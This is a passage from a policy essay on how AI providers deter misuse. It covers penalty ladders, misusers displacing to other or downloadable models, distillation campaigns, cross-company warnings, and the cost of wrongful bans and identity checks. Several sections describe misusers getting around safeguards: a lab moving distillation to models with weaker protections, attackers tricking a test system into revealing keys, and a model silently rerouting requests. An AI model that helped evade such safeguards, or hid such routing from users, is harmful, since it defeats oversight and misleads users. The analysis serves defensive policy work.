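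An AI provider can act much faster than a court. Within seconds, it can issue a warning, suspend an account or reroute a request to a weaker model. It is unclear how much this speed adds to deterrence, because the programmes changed the certainty and speed of penalties together. Hawken, Kulick and colleagues leave open how swift a penalty has to be. A provider could test this more easily than a court, by giving minor violators the same one-day suspension and randomly assigning it to start either immediately or three days later.

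A quick response also helps misusers work out what the provider detects. HOPE avoided much of this problem by announcing the rule and the penalty but keeping the test dates secret. Secret dates work for drug tests because a person who has used drugs can't easily change the result.

The biggest difference is probably how easily people can leave. Hawken and Kleiman thought officers had to be ready to arrest people who failed to appear for tests. When Washington State applied the same approach across its community supervision system, it found that offenders were running away. Kleiman (2016) reports in *Swift–Certain–Fair* that the programme improved substantially on earlier practice only after the state changed its penalties to discourage running away. This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because the evaluation compared participants with an earlier group of offenders, as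 *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* notes.

An AI user can escape a penalty by opening another account, so the cost of a replacement account limits how severe each graduated penalty can be. Suppose that access is worth $5 a day to a user and a replacement account costs $10. He will wait out a one-day suspension, but he will buy a new account if the suspension lasts more than two days. If a replacement costs $1,000, he has no financial reason to buy one unless the suspension exceeds 200 days. Providers that use graduated penalties therefore still need to make accounts harder to replace.

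### Who might respond to a ladder

Swift, certain and mild penalties are most promising for users who have something to lose and whom the provider can recognise, such as employees using a company account, security researchers with trusted access and small software businesses that have built a product around one provider's model. Even a brief suspension could be a nuisance these users want to avoid, and the threat of permanent removal would make the milder penalties before it more credible.

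Ordinary customers testing the rules may respond too, particularly if they have paid for a subscription and don't know where to buy a replacement. In HOPE's first pilot, 48% of participants violated the rules at least once, 32% at least twice and 22% at least three times. Roughly a third of those who committed a first violation stopped there, as did roughly a third of those who committed a second. Some would have stopped anyway, so the figures don't measure the effect of each penalty, but they show why a first offence needn't end in expulsion.

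Providers could also reward good behaviour. HOPE tested compliant participants less often and sometimes ended their probation years early. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluating Delaware's Decide Your Time Protocol for Drug-Users Under Community Supervision* (2018) also describes reduced testing as a reward in Delaware's programme. An AI provider could give customers with a long clean record higher usage limits or faster access to new features, which would also give them more to lose from a ban. But less monitoring would be a risky reward, because a patient misuser could earn it before he started misusing the model.

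Penalties may not need to rise steeply with each violation. Judge Alm eventually stopped increasing them for the most common violations if the offender admitted a positive test or promptly reported after missing an appointment. For minor AI misuse, several short suspensions might work as well as increasingly long ones, though nobody has tested this. Serious misuse needs a different response, because a provider that finds someone planning a biological attack can't treat the first offence as a chance for the user to learn.

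Graduated penalties are unlikely to affect the ScopeCreep developer, Alibaba's operators, thieves using a stolen key or a reseller's customers, because none of them relies on keeping one account of their own.

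## Whether blocked misusers give up or go elsewhere

Many misusers don't depend on any one account or AI company. Someone whom OpenAI bans can try Claude, Gemini or a model they run on their own hardware. Criminologists call it displacement when an offender who is blocked from one opportunity moves to another place, method, target or time. If every banned user moved and did just as much harm elsewhere, a company's enforcement would reduce misuse of its own service but not the total harm.

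Displacement also caps the severity of a ban, because a banned user can buy a new account or switch to another supplier, whichever is cheaper. If he can set up an equally useful rival model for $20, the ban costs him $20, whether a replacement account costs $100 or $1,000. Making accounts harder to replace adds to the penalty only for users who would find the alternatives worse or more expensive.

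Some offenders continue in the same place but change their behavior, like the hackers who cut their visits short after seeing a warning. Guan and Lo (2021) explain in *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* that this response, called restrictive deterrence, takes two forms. Offenders may commit fewer crimes, or they may get better at avoiding detection. A provider would count fewer flags in both cases, but only the first is likely to mean less damage.

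### What offenders do when an opportunity closes

Research on ordinary crime is fairly reassuring. In 2008 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that had made specific crimes harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the review covered 572 checks for displacement, and 26% of them found some. In another 27%, crime also fell in places or against targets that the project didn't cover, possibly because offenders overestimated how far the new measures extended. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison between the crime prevented and the crime that moved to other places, the projects still reduced crime overall, on average.

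The true rate of displacement may be higher, because evaluators could have missed offenders who left the district or took up internet fraud. Of the 572 checks, 272 were for crime moving to other places and only 49 were for offenders changing their methods.

Whether a blocked offender goes elsewhere depends on how motivated he is, how well he knows the alternatives and how close they are. If the local supermarket tightens its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one, but someone who steals for a living might. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no shift to other likely crimes. This is encouraging for identity checks on AI accounts, though the result may not apply if only one company introduces them.

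People blocked from misusing one AI model can easily switch to another. Opening an account with another provider takes minutes, and instructions written for one model often work on others. The low displacement rates for ordinary crime are therefore a poor guide to what professional fraudsters will do, though they may be a better guide to the behavior of people who misused a model mainly because it was already open.

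### Attacks for hire

The market for denial-of-service attacks is a closer comparison, and researchers can measure it better than AI misuse. Their decoy servers record attacks regardless of which booter sold them, so a customer who switches booters still shows up in the total. The table combines estimates from Collier and colleagues for the years to 2018 and from Vu and colleagues for 2022 and 2023.

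| Action against booters | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domain names, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20% to 40% | about 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | no significant fall | – |

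Displacement was incomplete and took time. The total number of attacks fell, so customers can't all have found another booter within a day. But attacks always recovered, usually within three months.

The longest effect came from closing a forum section that was the main place where sellers advertised. The closure took no booter offline, but it made sellers harder for new customers to find. Vu and colleagues report that Britain's National Crime Agency later took a similar approach, sending Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and that booters have almost disappeared from search results. AI companies could also ask search engines and online marketplaces to remove advertisements for unauthorised resellers.

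In December 2018 the FBI took seven working booters offline, including two of the three largest. The third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market, according to Collier and colleagues, and growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters came back under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic records from an internet exchange and two internet providers to study the same operation, and also found only a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues think sellers also began to use a type of attack that the decoy servers couldn't record, so the servers may have missed some of the displacement.

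The operation in December 2022 was larger, and hit about half of the active booters. Of the 48 that police seized, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. About three quarters of the internet addresses that tried to reach a seized booter tried only one, so most customers may have known of only one. Attacks fell at first but then recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived, and small new ones opened. Attacks also tend to fall around Christmas, so the operation may have caused only part of the initial drop.

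When police seized 11 booters the following May, nine of them for the second time, all 11 came back. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only weakly committed operators. If so, repeating the same measure achieves less each time, because the remaining operators know how to recover from it. An AI company may see the same pattern if it tightens its rules in stages.

Small inconveniences can still drive away many of a criminal business's customers. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and a study that Collier and colleagues cite found that only 11% of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to paying in Bitcoin. Some of the rest may have gone to a competitor, and the booter probably stayed profitable.

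### Who moves and who drops out

The customers who drop out tend to be the least active. In *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2020) used Bitcoin records to study 24 closures of darknet markets, websites that sell drugs, stolen card details and other illegal goods. Total trade recovered within nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases. Users who moved to another market had typically traded about $3,900 in all, ten times as much as those who didn't. About two thirds of those who moved went to the same market, usually the one with the most trade.

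Counting the people who give up can make enforcement look more effective than it is. Suppose 80 people each cause $100 of damage with an AI model and another 20 each cause $1,000. If a crackdown makes the 80 give up while the 20 move to another supplier, the number of misusers falls by 80%, but total damage falls by only 29%, from $28,000 to $20,000.

How a market closes may affect how easily its sellers move. In July 2017 the FBI took down AlphaBay, a leading darknet market, without announcing it. Many users fled to a smaller market, Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, collecting information on its users, before they closed it and revealed what they had done. In *Lost in the Dream* (2018), van Wegberg and Verburgh examined the 220 vendors who joined the next leading site, Dream Market, that July and August. They traced 131 of them to AlphaBay,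 Hansa or both, but only about 2% of the 220 had come from Hansa alone.

Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so it had fewer vendors to lose. But the vendors without a traceable history may include some who discarded their old names, encryption keys and customer reviews because they no longer knew what evidence the police had against them. That is a heavy loss for a darknet seller, since buyers choose sellers by reputation, but a user who loses an ordinary AI account loses no reputation with it. Police could still make banned users distrust resellers by secretly running a few, as the National Crime Agency did with booters.

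Moving can also expose offenders to other criminals. In *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, Waldner and Moeller (2024) studied 83 Swedish vendors who rejected the successor to their closed market and moved to Archetyp, a German-run site. When Archetyp also closed, its users overwhelmed a smaller market, Abacus, which vanished within weeks. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*, many believe its operators ran off with the money. Archetyp's closure also made users more careful, and a forum filled up with advice on shutting accounts safely and resetting identities.

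Movements like these may be partly predictable. *The network of online stolen data markets* (2023) found that vendors' earlier movements between markets predicted where vendors went after a police operation. AI companies sometimes get similar clues when users show them code that names other companies' models.

### Misusers who switch models

The clearest case of displacement between AI models involves the Chinese AI company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models. Its researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into practice problems, planning to train on the American models' solutions. They tried Anthropic's Fable first. Anthropic reports that its safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu gave up on Fable. It says employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to a rival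 company's leading model because they judged that both had weaker safeguards.

Zhipu used the rival's model to solve the problems and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Fable's safeguards therefore protected Fable, but Zhipu may have lost little if the rival's model was nearly as good. This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its newest safeguards work, though it concedes that an older Claude model was easier to misuse. British car thieves responded similarly to steering locks, by stealing older cars. Unlike a car manufacturer, Anthropic can add safeguards to an old model or withdraw it.

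Apart from distillation, none of the misuse Anthropic described in September 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos models. The company credits its safeguards for the lack of malicious hacking with those models. That fits the Zhipu case, but Fable was on sale for only part of the period, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new. Misusers may also have used cheaper models because those were good enough.

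Other operators use several companies' models at once, so if they lose one, they can move its work to another. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps had Claude play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. The studio also paid real people to make the apps look authentic, and a small model from another company suggested their replies. A third model produced pictures. A Russian-speaking extortionist got access to several providers' models in one theft, by tricking an AI vendor's test system into revealing its keys.

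Some blocked misusers don't need the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had eventually gone ahead without that help. The wider programme appeared to involve at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, and to run AI models, notably Chinese ones, on its own machines.

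The refusal may have delayed or weakened the campaign, but OpenAI gives no evidence that it did. In the influence operations and scams it studied, OpenAI found that success depended less on AI-written text than on the popularity of the accounts that posted it. So an operation that already has an audience loses little when it has to write its posts with a weaker model.

### What downloadable models put out of reach

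Even if every AI company that monitors its users worked together to ban a misuser, he could still download a model. As of late 2026, the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best hosted ones. Banning him from hosted models therefore denies him, at most, the capabilities that downloadable models don't yet have.

Switching to a weaker model makes almost no difference to a blocked misuser who wants a fraudulent letter. It matters more for an attack that an AI agent has to carry out in many steps, because a weaker agent is more likely to get stuck. The most capable downloadable models also need more hardware than most people own, so many users pay hosting companies to run them, and those companies could monitor how the models are used if they chose to.

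If downloadable models trailed hosted ones by six months, a skill that appeared in a hosted model in January would be available to anyone with enough hardware by July. Excluding misusers from hosted models could therefore only delay their misuse of each new skill. Software companies can use such a delay to fix security flaws, which was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Six months would help much less against a biological weapon, since vaccines and medicines usually take longer to develop.

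Distillation can shorten the delay. Anthropic found in its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking, even when the copied conversations contain little on those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Several of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, publish downloadable models, so a successful campaign could give Claude's abilities to people nobody monitors. Enforcement against distillation therefore affects how much other bans can achieve.

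A ban can do harm if it pushes someone from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. Suppose a fraudster could cause $1,000 of damage a month with a hosted model if it refused nothing, but its classifiers block half of his work, so he causes only $500. A downloadable model is 30% less useful to him but refuses nothing, so he could cause $700 with it. A ban then raises the monthly damage by $200 if he moves to the downloadable model and lowers it by $500 if he gives up. On average, the ban reduces damage only if the chance that he moves is below five in seven, or about 71%.

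A well-informed fraudster in this position would have switched to the downloadable model before the ban, so the main danger is that a ban prompts people to look for alternatives they hadn't considered. If he could do only $300 of damage with that model, the ban would help even if he were certain to switch.

A provider also can no longer see what a user is doing with its model after it bans him. OpenAI learned about the Chinese programme because one of its members kept using ChatGPT to polish his reports after ChatGPT had refused to help with the plan. OpenAI lost that source of information when it banned the account. A provider might sometimes learn more by leaving an account open and blocking its harmful requests, especially if it is still tracing the other people involved. It would have to weigh this benefit against the harm the user might do with requests that the classifiers miss.

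Moving to another service can make a misuser easier to catch or less able to do damage. In one case that Anthropic describes, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their login details. A banned criminal who bought from this group would have become a victim, but so would an honest programmer looking for a discount, so such scams shouldn't be encouraged as a form of enforcement.

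### Warning other companies

When misusers spread their work over several AI companies, those companies can warn one another. The dating apps show why this could help. A monitor reading any one conversation would have seen Claude playing what looked like an ordinary companion character, with no sign that the customer thought he was talking to a person. The companies whose models suggested replies or edited pictures could see even less of the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts it attributed to the studio, told the other AI companies what it had found, and sent Apple and Google details of how the apps had avoided their reviews.

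A simple calculation shows how much sharing might add. Suppose that a project needs 100 harmful queries, that the user splits them equally among four companies, and that each query has a 5% chance of detection. The chance that at least one company catches him is still 99.4%. But each company sees only 25 queries and has a 72% chance of catching him, so the chance that all four do is only about 27%. If the first company to catch him warned the others and they could recognise him, the chance that all four knew about him would rise to 99.4%.

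Warning other companies about a blocked user raises both certainty and severity. Those companies are more likely to find him, and a ban is a harsher penalty if he can't simply move to a competitor. Sharing warnings is therefore a better remedy for displacement than making it harder to return to one company, which doesn't stop him from going elsewhere.

Recognising the same fraudster at another provider is the hard part. Companies can exchange digital fingerprints of known child abuse images because copies of an image are often identical, but a fraudster can use a different name, card and email address with each provider and word his requests differently. If he buys access through resellers, two companies may each see a different reseller, with nothing to link them. Anthropic published the web domains and a network address that the dating studio used. Other companies can easily check these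 against their own records, but the studio can also read the list and replace them. A description of how the operation worked should stay useful for longer, though somebody has to build a new detector from it.

Privacy law restricts what companies can share. In the United States, companies that carry messages for the public generally may not voluntarily disclose the contents, with some exceptions. It is unsettled how far this rule covers conversations with a chatbot. European data protection law accepts fraud prevention as a reason for using personal data, but only where the use is strictly necessary. A company could more easily justify sharing a payment card number that appeared on 50 fake accounts than the text of someone's conversations. Contracts with business customers may also forbid disclosure.

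If rival companies agreed to refuse the same customers, a customer could also accuse them under competition law of organising a boycott. The companies can reduce this risk by sharing evidence but deciding separately what to do. This is slower than using a common blacklist, but a second company may notice that the first was wrong. If four companies shared a blacklist and each wrongly banned one honest customer in 1,000, an honest customer who used all four would have about a 0.4% chance of losing access to them all.

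Sharing also depends on companies being willing to take part. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller to collect conversations with American models, so it would have little reason to report its customers. A warning about Zhipu's campaign could help the rival company stop it, but Zhipu could then look for another model with weak safeguards. To prevent that, the companies with the strongest models would have to agree on a minimum level of protection, or governments would have to require one. Misusers would then have to settle for weaker models.

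## What enforcement costs legitimate users

If AI companies agreed on stricter safeguards, some honest customers would suffer. Broader detection would wrongly flag more of them, and making bans harder to escape would do more harm to each customer banned by mistake.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to misusers, and can run its detector on a narrow or wide setting.

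| | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misusers caught | 80% | 95% |
| Share of honest users flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| Misusers flagged | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Honest users flagged | 9,990 | 99,900 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 44% | 9% |

The wide setting flags only 1% of honest users, but more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong because honest users outnumber misusers by 999 to one. Switching from the narrow setting to the wide one catches another 1,500 misusers and flags another 89,910 honest users, or about 60 for each extra misuser caught.

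The same detector's flags are right much more often where misuse is common. If one account in ten belonged to a misuser, 91% of the wide setting's flags would be right. A provider could therefore use the wide setting only on accounts that already look suspicious, such as thousands that signed up from one network within an hour.

Suppose that every flag leads to a ban, and that a wrongful ban costs an honest user $100. Honest users then lose about $1 million in total on the narrow setting and about $10 million on the wide one. Keeping the narrow setting but raising the cost of each ban to $1,000 also brings the total to about $10 million.

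A ban can harm an honest user more than a misuser. A programmer may lose months of saved work, whereas the ScopeCreep malware developer lost almost nothing when his accounts were closed. But an honest user will usually win an appeal more easily.

### How mistakes weaken deterrence

Becker's case for heavy fines assumed that only offenders pay them. If innocent people are penalized too, a heavier penalty also harms them. In the example, adding $100 to the cost of a ban costs honest users another $1 million on the narrow setting and another $10 million on the wide one. If the increase would prevent $2 million of damage, it is worth making only on the narrow setting. The best penalty is lower when the detector makes more mistakes, so a provider that widens its detection should usually reduce the penalty for being flagged.

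Mistakes also make obeying the rules less worthwhile. If the provider penalises misusers with probability p and honest users with probability q, and the penalty costs S, then misusing the model raises a person's expected penalty by only

(p − q) × S

The deterrent is the expected penalty for misuse minus the expected penalty for honest use. If a ban costs a user $1,000 and the provider detects 5% of misuse, the deterrent is $50 when no honest users are banned and $40 when 1% are, a loss of one fifth. With a 95% detection rate, the same mistakes would reduce the deterrent by only about 1%, so they matter most when detection is poor.

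Every honest user in this example also faces an expected loss of $10 from having an account. Someone who gets less than $10 of value from the service would do better to leave. A biologist might stop asking about viruses if such questions caused most of the wrongful bans.

### What the appeal figures show

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The table adds Anthropic's figures for late 2024 and early 2025.

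| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Less accurate detection, more lenient reviewers, or a backlog of older cases would each explain the larger rise in overturned bans.

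Failed appeals don't necessarily come from innocent users, since a spammer can also fill in the form and loses nothing if Anthropic turns him down. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, treats the nine in ten appeals that failed as evidence that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent people than miss one offender. The article assumes that most people who appeal are developers and other heavy users with a genuine need for Claude.

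The low rate of overturned bans doesn't show that the bans were accurate either, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans in early 2026. Spammers with many banned accounts probably didn't appeal every ban, but honest users may also have given up, or opened another account because that was quicker. Reviewers can also uphold a wrong ban or overturn a correct one. Some of the overturned bans may date from an earlier period, and some appeals were probably still pending when this one ended.

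Two simple extrapolations from these figures give very different estimates of wrongful bans. If Anthropic overturned every wrongful ban and no others, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in those six months. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as reviewers found appealed ones to be, the number was about 1.2 million.

A provider could get a much better estimate of how often it bans users by mistake by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they found 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 3%. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) can't provide this estimate because it covers only some features of Claude.ai and stops at the end of 2025.

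### What identity checks cost

Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the company would require identification only from a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal instead of losing access, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The company's written terms are looser, allowing checks "in certain circumstances", which Anthropic doesn't define, as Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* points out.

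The identity check can collect an image of the document, the ID number, the user's date of birth, a photo or video, and a face template, which is a set of measurements that software can use to recognise the face. Persona, an outside company, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic promises it won't copy these images to its own systems, train its models on them or share them for marketing. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, and Anthropic will hand them over if the law requires it. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic gives no figure for how long Persona keeps them.

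Some customers also distrust Persona because Founders Fund, which the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. When users of the chat service Discord made the same complaint earlier, Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said that Thiel has no role in Persona's operations.

Persona encrypts the data, but no company can rule out a breach, and customers can't change their faces afterward as they could a stolen password. In October 2025, Discord said that a breach at a support contractor (not Persona) might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals over users' ages.

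Other customers can't pass the check. Anthropic accepts only an original, unexpired physical document with a photo. It refuses scans, driving licences stored on a phone and temporary paper IDs, so someone whose wallet was recently stolen may be unable to prove who he is. Anthropic gives customers several attempts and a help form, but it is unknown how many honest people still fail.

OpenAI has similar rules for developers, according to 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. The article also describes software that ChatGPT has used since January 2026 to estimate users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is most active. Adults misclassified as children get a restricted service until they verify their identity with a selfie, a document or both, depending on where they live.

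People in danger have a further reason to avoid identity checks. A journalist investigating her own government, or someone asking about an abortion where it is illegal, may need an account that nobody can trace. Anthropic promises not to share identity data except in response to valid legal demands, so the promise doesn't help someone who fears the authorities. These users can keep the ordinary service if the provider asks for documents only before it opens dangerous capabilities, but if it also makes routine checks, they can never be sure that they won't be asked.

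Even a genuine document may lead to a ban. *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (Meduza, 2026) reports that, in October 2026, users living outside Russia said Anthropic had closed their accounts as soon as they uploaded Russian passports. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. The cause is uncertain because the claims come from the users themselves and Anthropic had not commented. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in Russia or China, but some people with Chinese passports passed verification.

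Anthropic's rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country and, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains, anyone who works for a company registered in one, even from abroad. The rules don't mention nationality. A passport doesn't show where its owner lives or who employs them. If enforcement software treats a passport as evidence of either, it will ban emigrants who have broken no rule.

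### When a ban reaches a whole company

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with more than 60 Claude accounts, apparently because of a false positive. Employees lost their conversation histories and the links they had built between Claude and other software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Anthropic's email didn't name the rule Belo had supposedly broken, and the company could appeal only through a Google form. Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, complained on Twitter, and the company had its access back after 15 hours.

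Companies that attract less attention may wait longer. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, on the forum Hacker News, the user alpinisme described a similar suspension of about 70 people at an agricultural technology company. Each received an email that looked like a personal ban. A day and a half later, Anthropic still hadn't replied to their appeal. The company's separate API account kept working, and the company received a bill for it, so anyone there who was misusing Claude could have continued through the API.

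Nobody outside Anthropic knows what caused that suspension, and a penalty like this frightens people without teaching them what to stop doing. The staff wondered whether their conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had triggered it, and alpinisme complained that they couldn't avoid a mistake nobody had explained to them.

Banning whole companies also multiplies false positives. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of users and one flag suspends everyone, a company with 70 honest employees has a 6.8% chance of losing access (1 − 0.999^70). If it wrongly flags 1% of users, the chance is about 50%.

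Providers sometimes have good reason to act against an organisation. A reseller's whole business may break the rules, and a company that risks losing access for everyone will supervise its staff more closely. But an employer can't discipline the right person unless the provider says who broke the rules, or at least what that person did.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that uses the API can attach a separate identifier to each of its users. If OpenAI suspects one of them of hacking, it may then cut off only that user, after human review and warnings. If the business doesn't supply identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. This gives honest businesses a reason to help with detection. A reseller could get around user-level cutoffs by inventing a new identifier for every request, so the provider still needs the power to suspend the whole organisation.

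### Matching the penalty to the evidence

A provider can estimate how sure it needs to be before it acts. Let w be the chance that a flagged user is a misuser, B the damage prevented if he is, and H the harm done if he is honest. Acting does more good than harm if

w > H/(B + H)

If a ban prevents $500 of damage by a misuser and costs an honest user $500, the provider should be more than 50% sure before banning anyone. Neither setting in the earlier example is accurate enough for automatic bans, since their flags are right 44% and 9% of the time. If an identity check prevents $100 of damage on average and costs an honest user $5, the provider needs to be only about 5% sure, and both settings are accurate enough. When the suspected offence is a biological attack, the damage prevented is so large that weak evidence can justify suspending the account at once while someone investigates.

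Human review makes the evidence stronger. Suppose reviewers clear 90% of flagged honest users and mistakenly clear 5% of flagged misusers. On the narrow setting, the provider would ban 7,600 misusers and 999 honest users, so 88% of its bans would be correct. Review would take about 1,500 hours at five minutes per flag. On the wide setting, it would take about 9,100 hours, and slightly more than half of the bans would still be wrong. A provider using the wide setting would need better reviewers or milder penalties.

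Reviewers can also simply agree with the software. One of the banned users in Georgia received a letter saying that Anthropic's staff had confirmed its automated systems' findings, but the letter didn't say what he had done.

A stated reason lets an honest user correct a misunderstanding. One customer wrote in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* that OpenAI had accused him of hacking when he had only been building web pages, and that the warning didn't identify the activity that had caused it. OpenAI is more specific when users lose trusted access because of their plan or security settings. It directs them to a notice that identifies which requirement changed, though they may have to verify their identity again and wait for another review.

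Until June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model passed some requests about developing AI to a weaker model without telling the user. After criticism, the company made the switch visible and began giving API customers a reason, Fortune (2026) reported.

A provider can avoid revealing too much about its detectors by naming the rule and the approximate date, such as "malware, early June", without quoting the message. An honest programmer could then explain what he was working on that week, while a malware developer who had sent hundreds of requests would learn fairly little.

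Faster appeals reduce the harm that wrongful bans do to honest users. If a ban costs an honest user $20 a day, cutting the wait from 20 days to one reduces the loss from $400 to $20. A misuser gains nothing from a quicker answer as long as reviewers reject the appeal. But the volume of appeals makes it hard to answer them quickly. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in early 2026 would take about 66,000 hours to review, or roughly 70 people working full time for six months. Anthropic warns that its replies are taking longer than usual.

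OpenAI's temporary suspensions for suspected hacking end after seven days, so an honest business suspended by mistake loses at most a week of access, even if it never gets an answer to its appeal. But misusers also get their access back, so automatic expiry suits doubtful cases better than proven ones.

Providers can also reduce the harm of identity checks by asking for documents only after a warning sign. In the base-rate example, a provider that checked everyone would ask 9,990,000 honest people for their passports. If it checked only users flagged by the wide setting, it would ask 99,900 honest people and still reach 95% of the misusers. Some of those misusers would pass with borrowed or stolen documents.

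Honest users who can't or won't complete the check would still lose their accounts. If 5% of the flagged honest users were in that position, that would be about 5,000 people, half as many as under automatic bans on the narrow setting. A provider could reduce that number further by offering another way to pass, such as a video call or confirmation from the user's employer.
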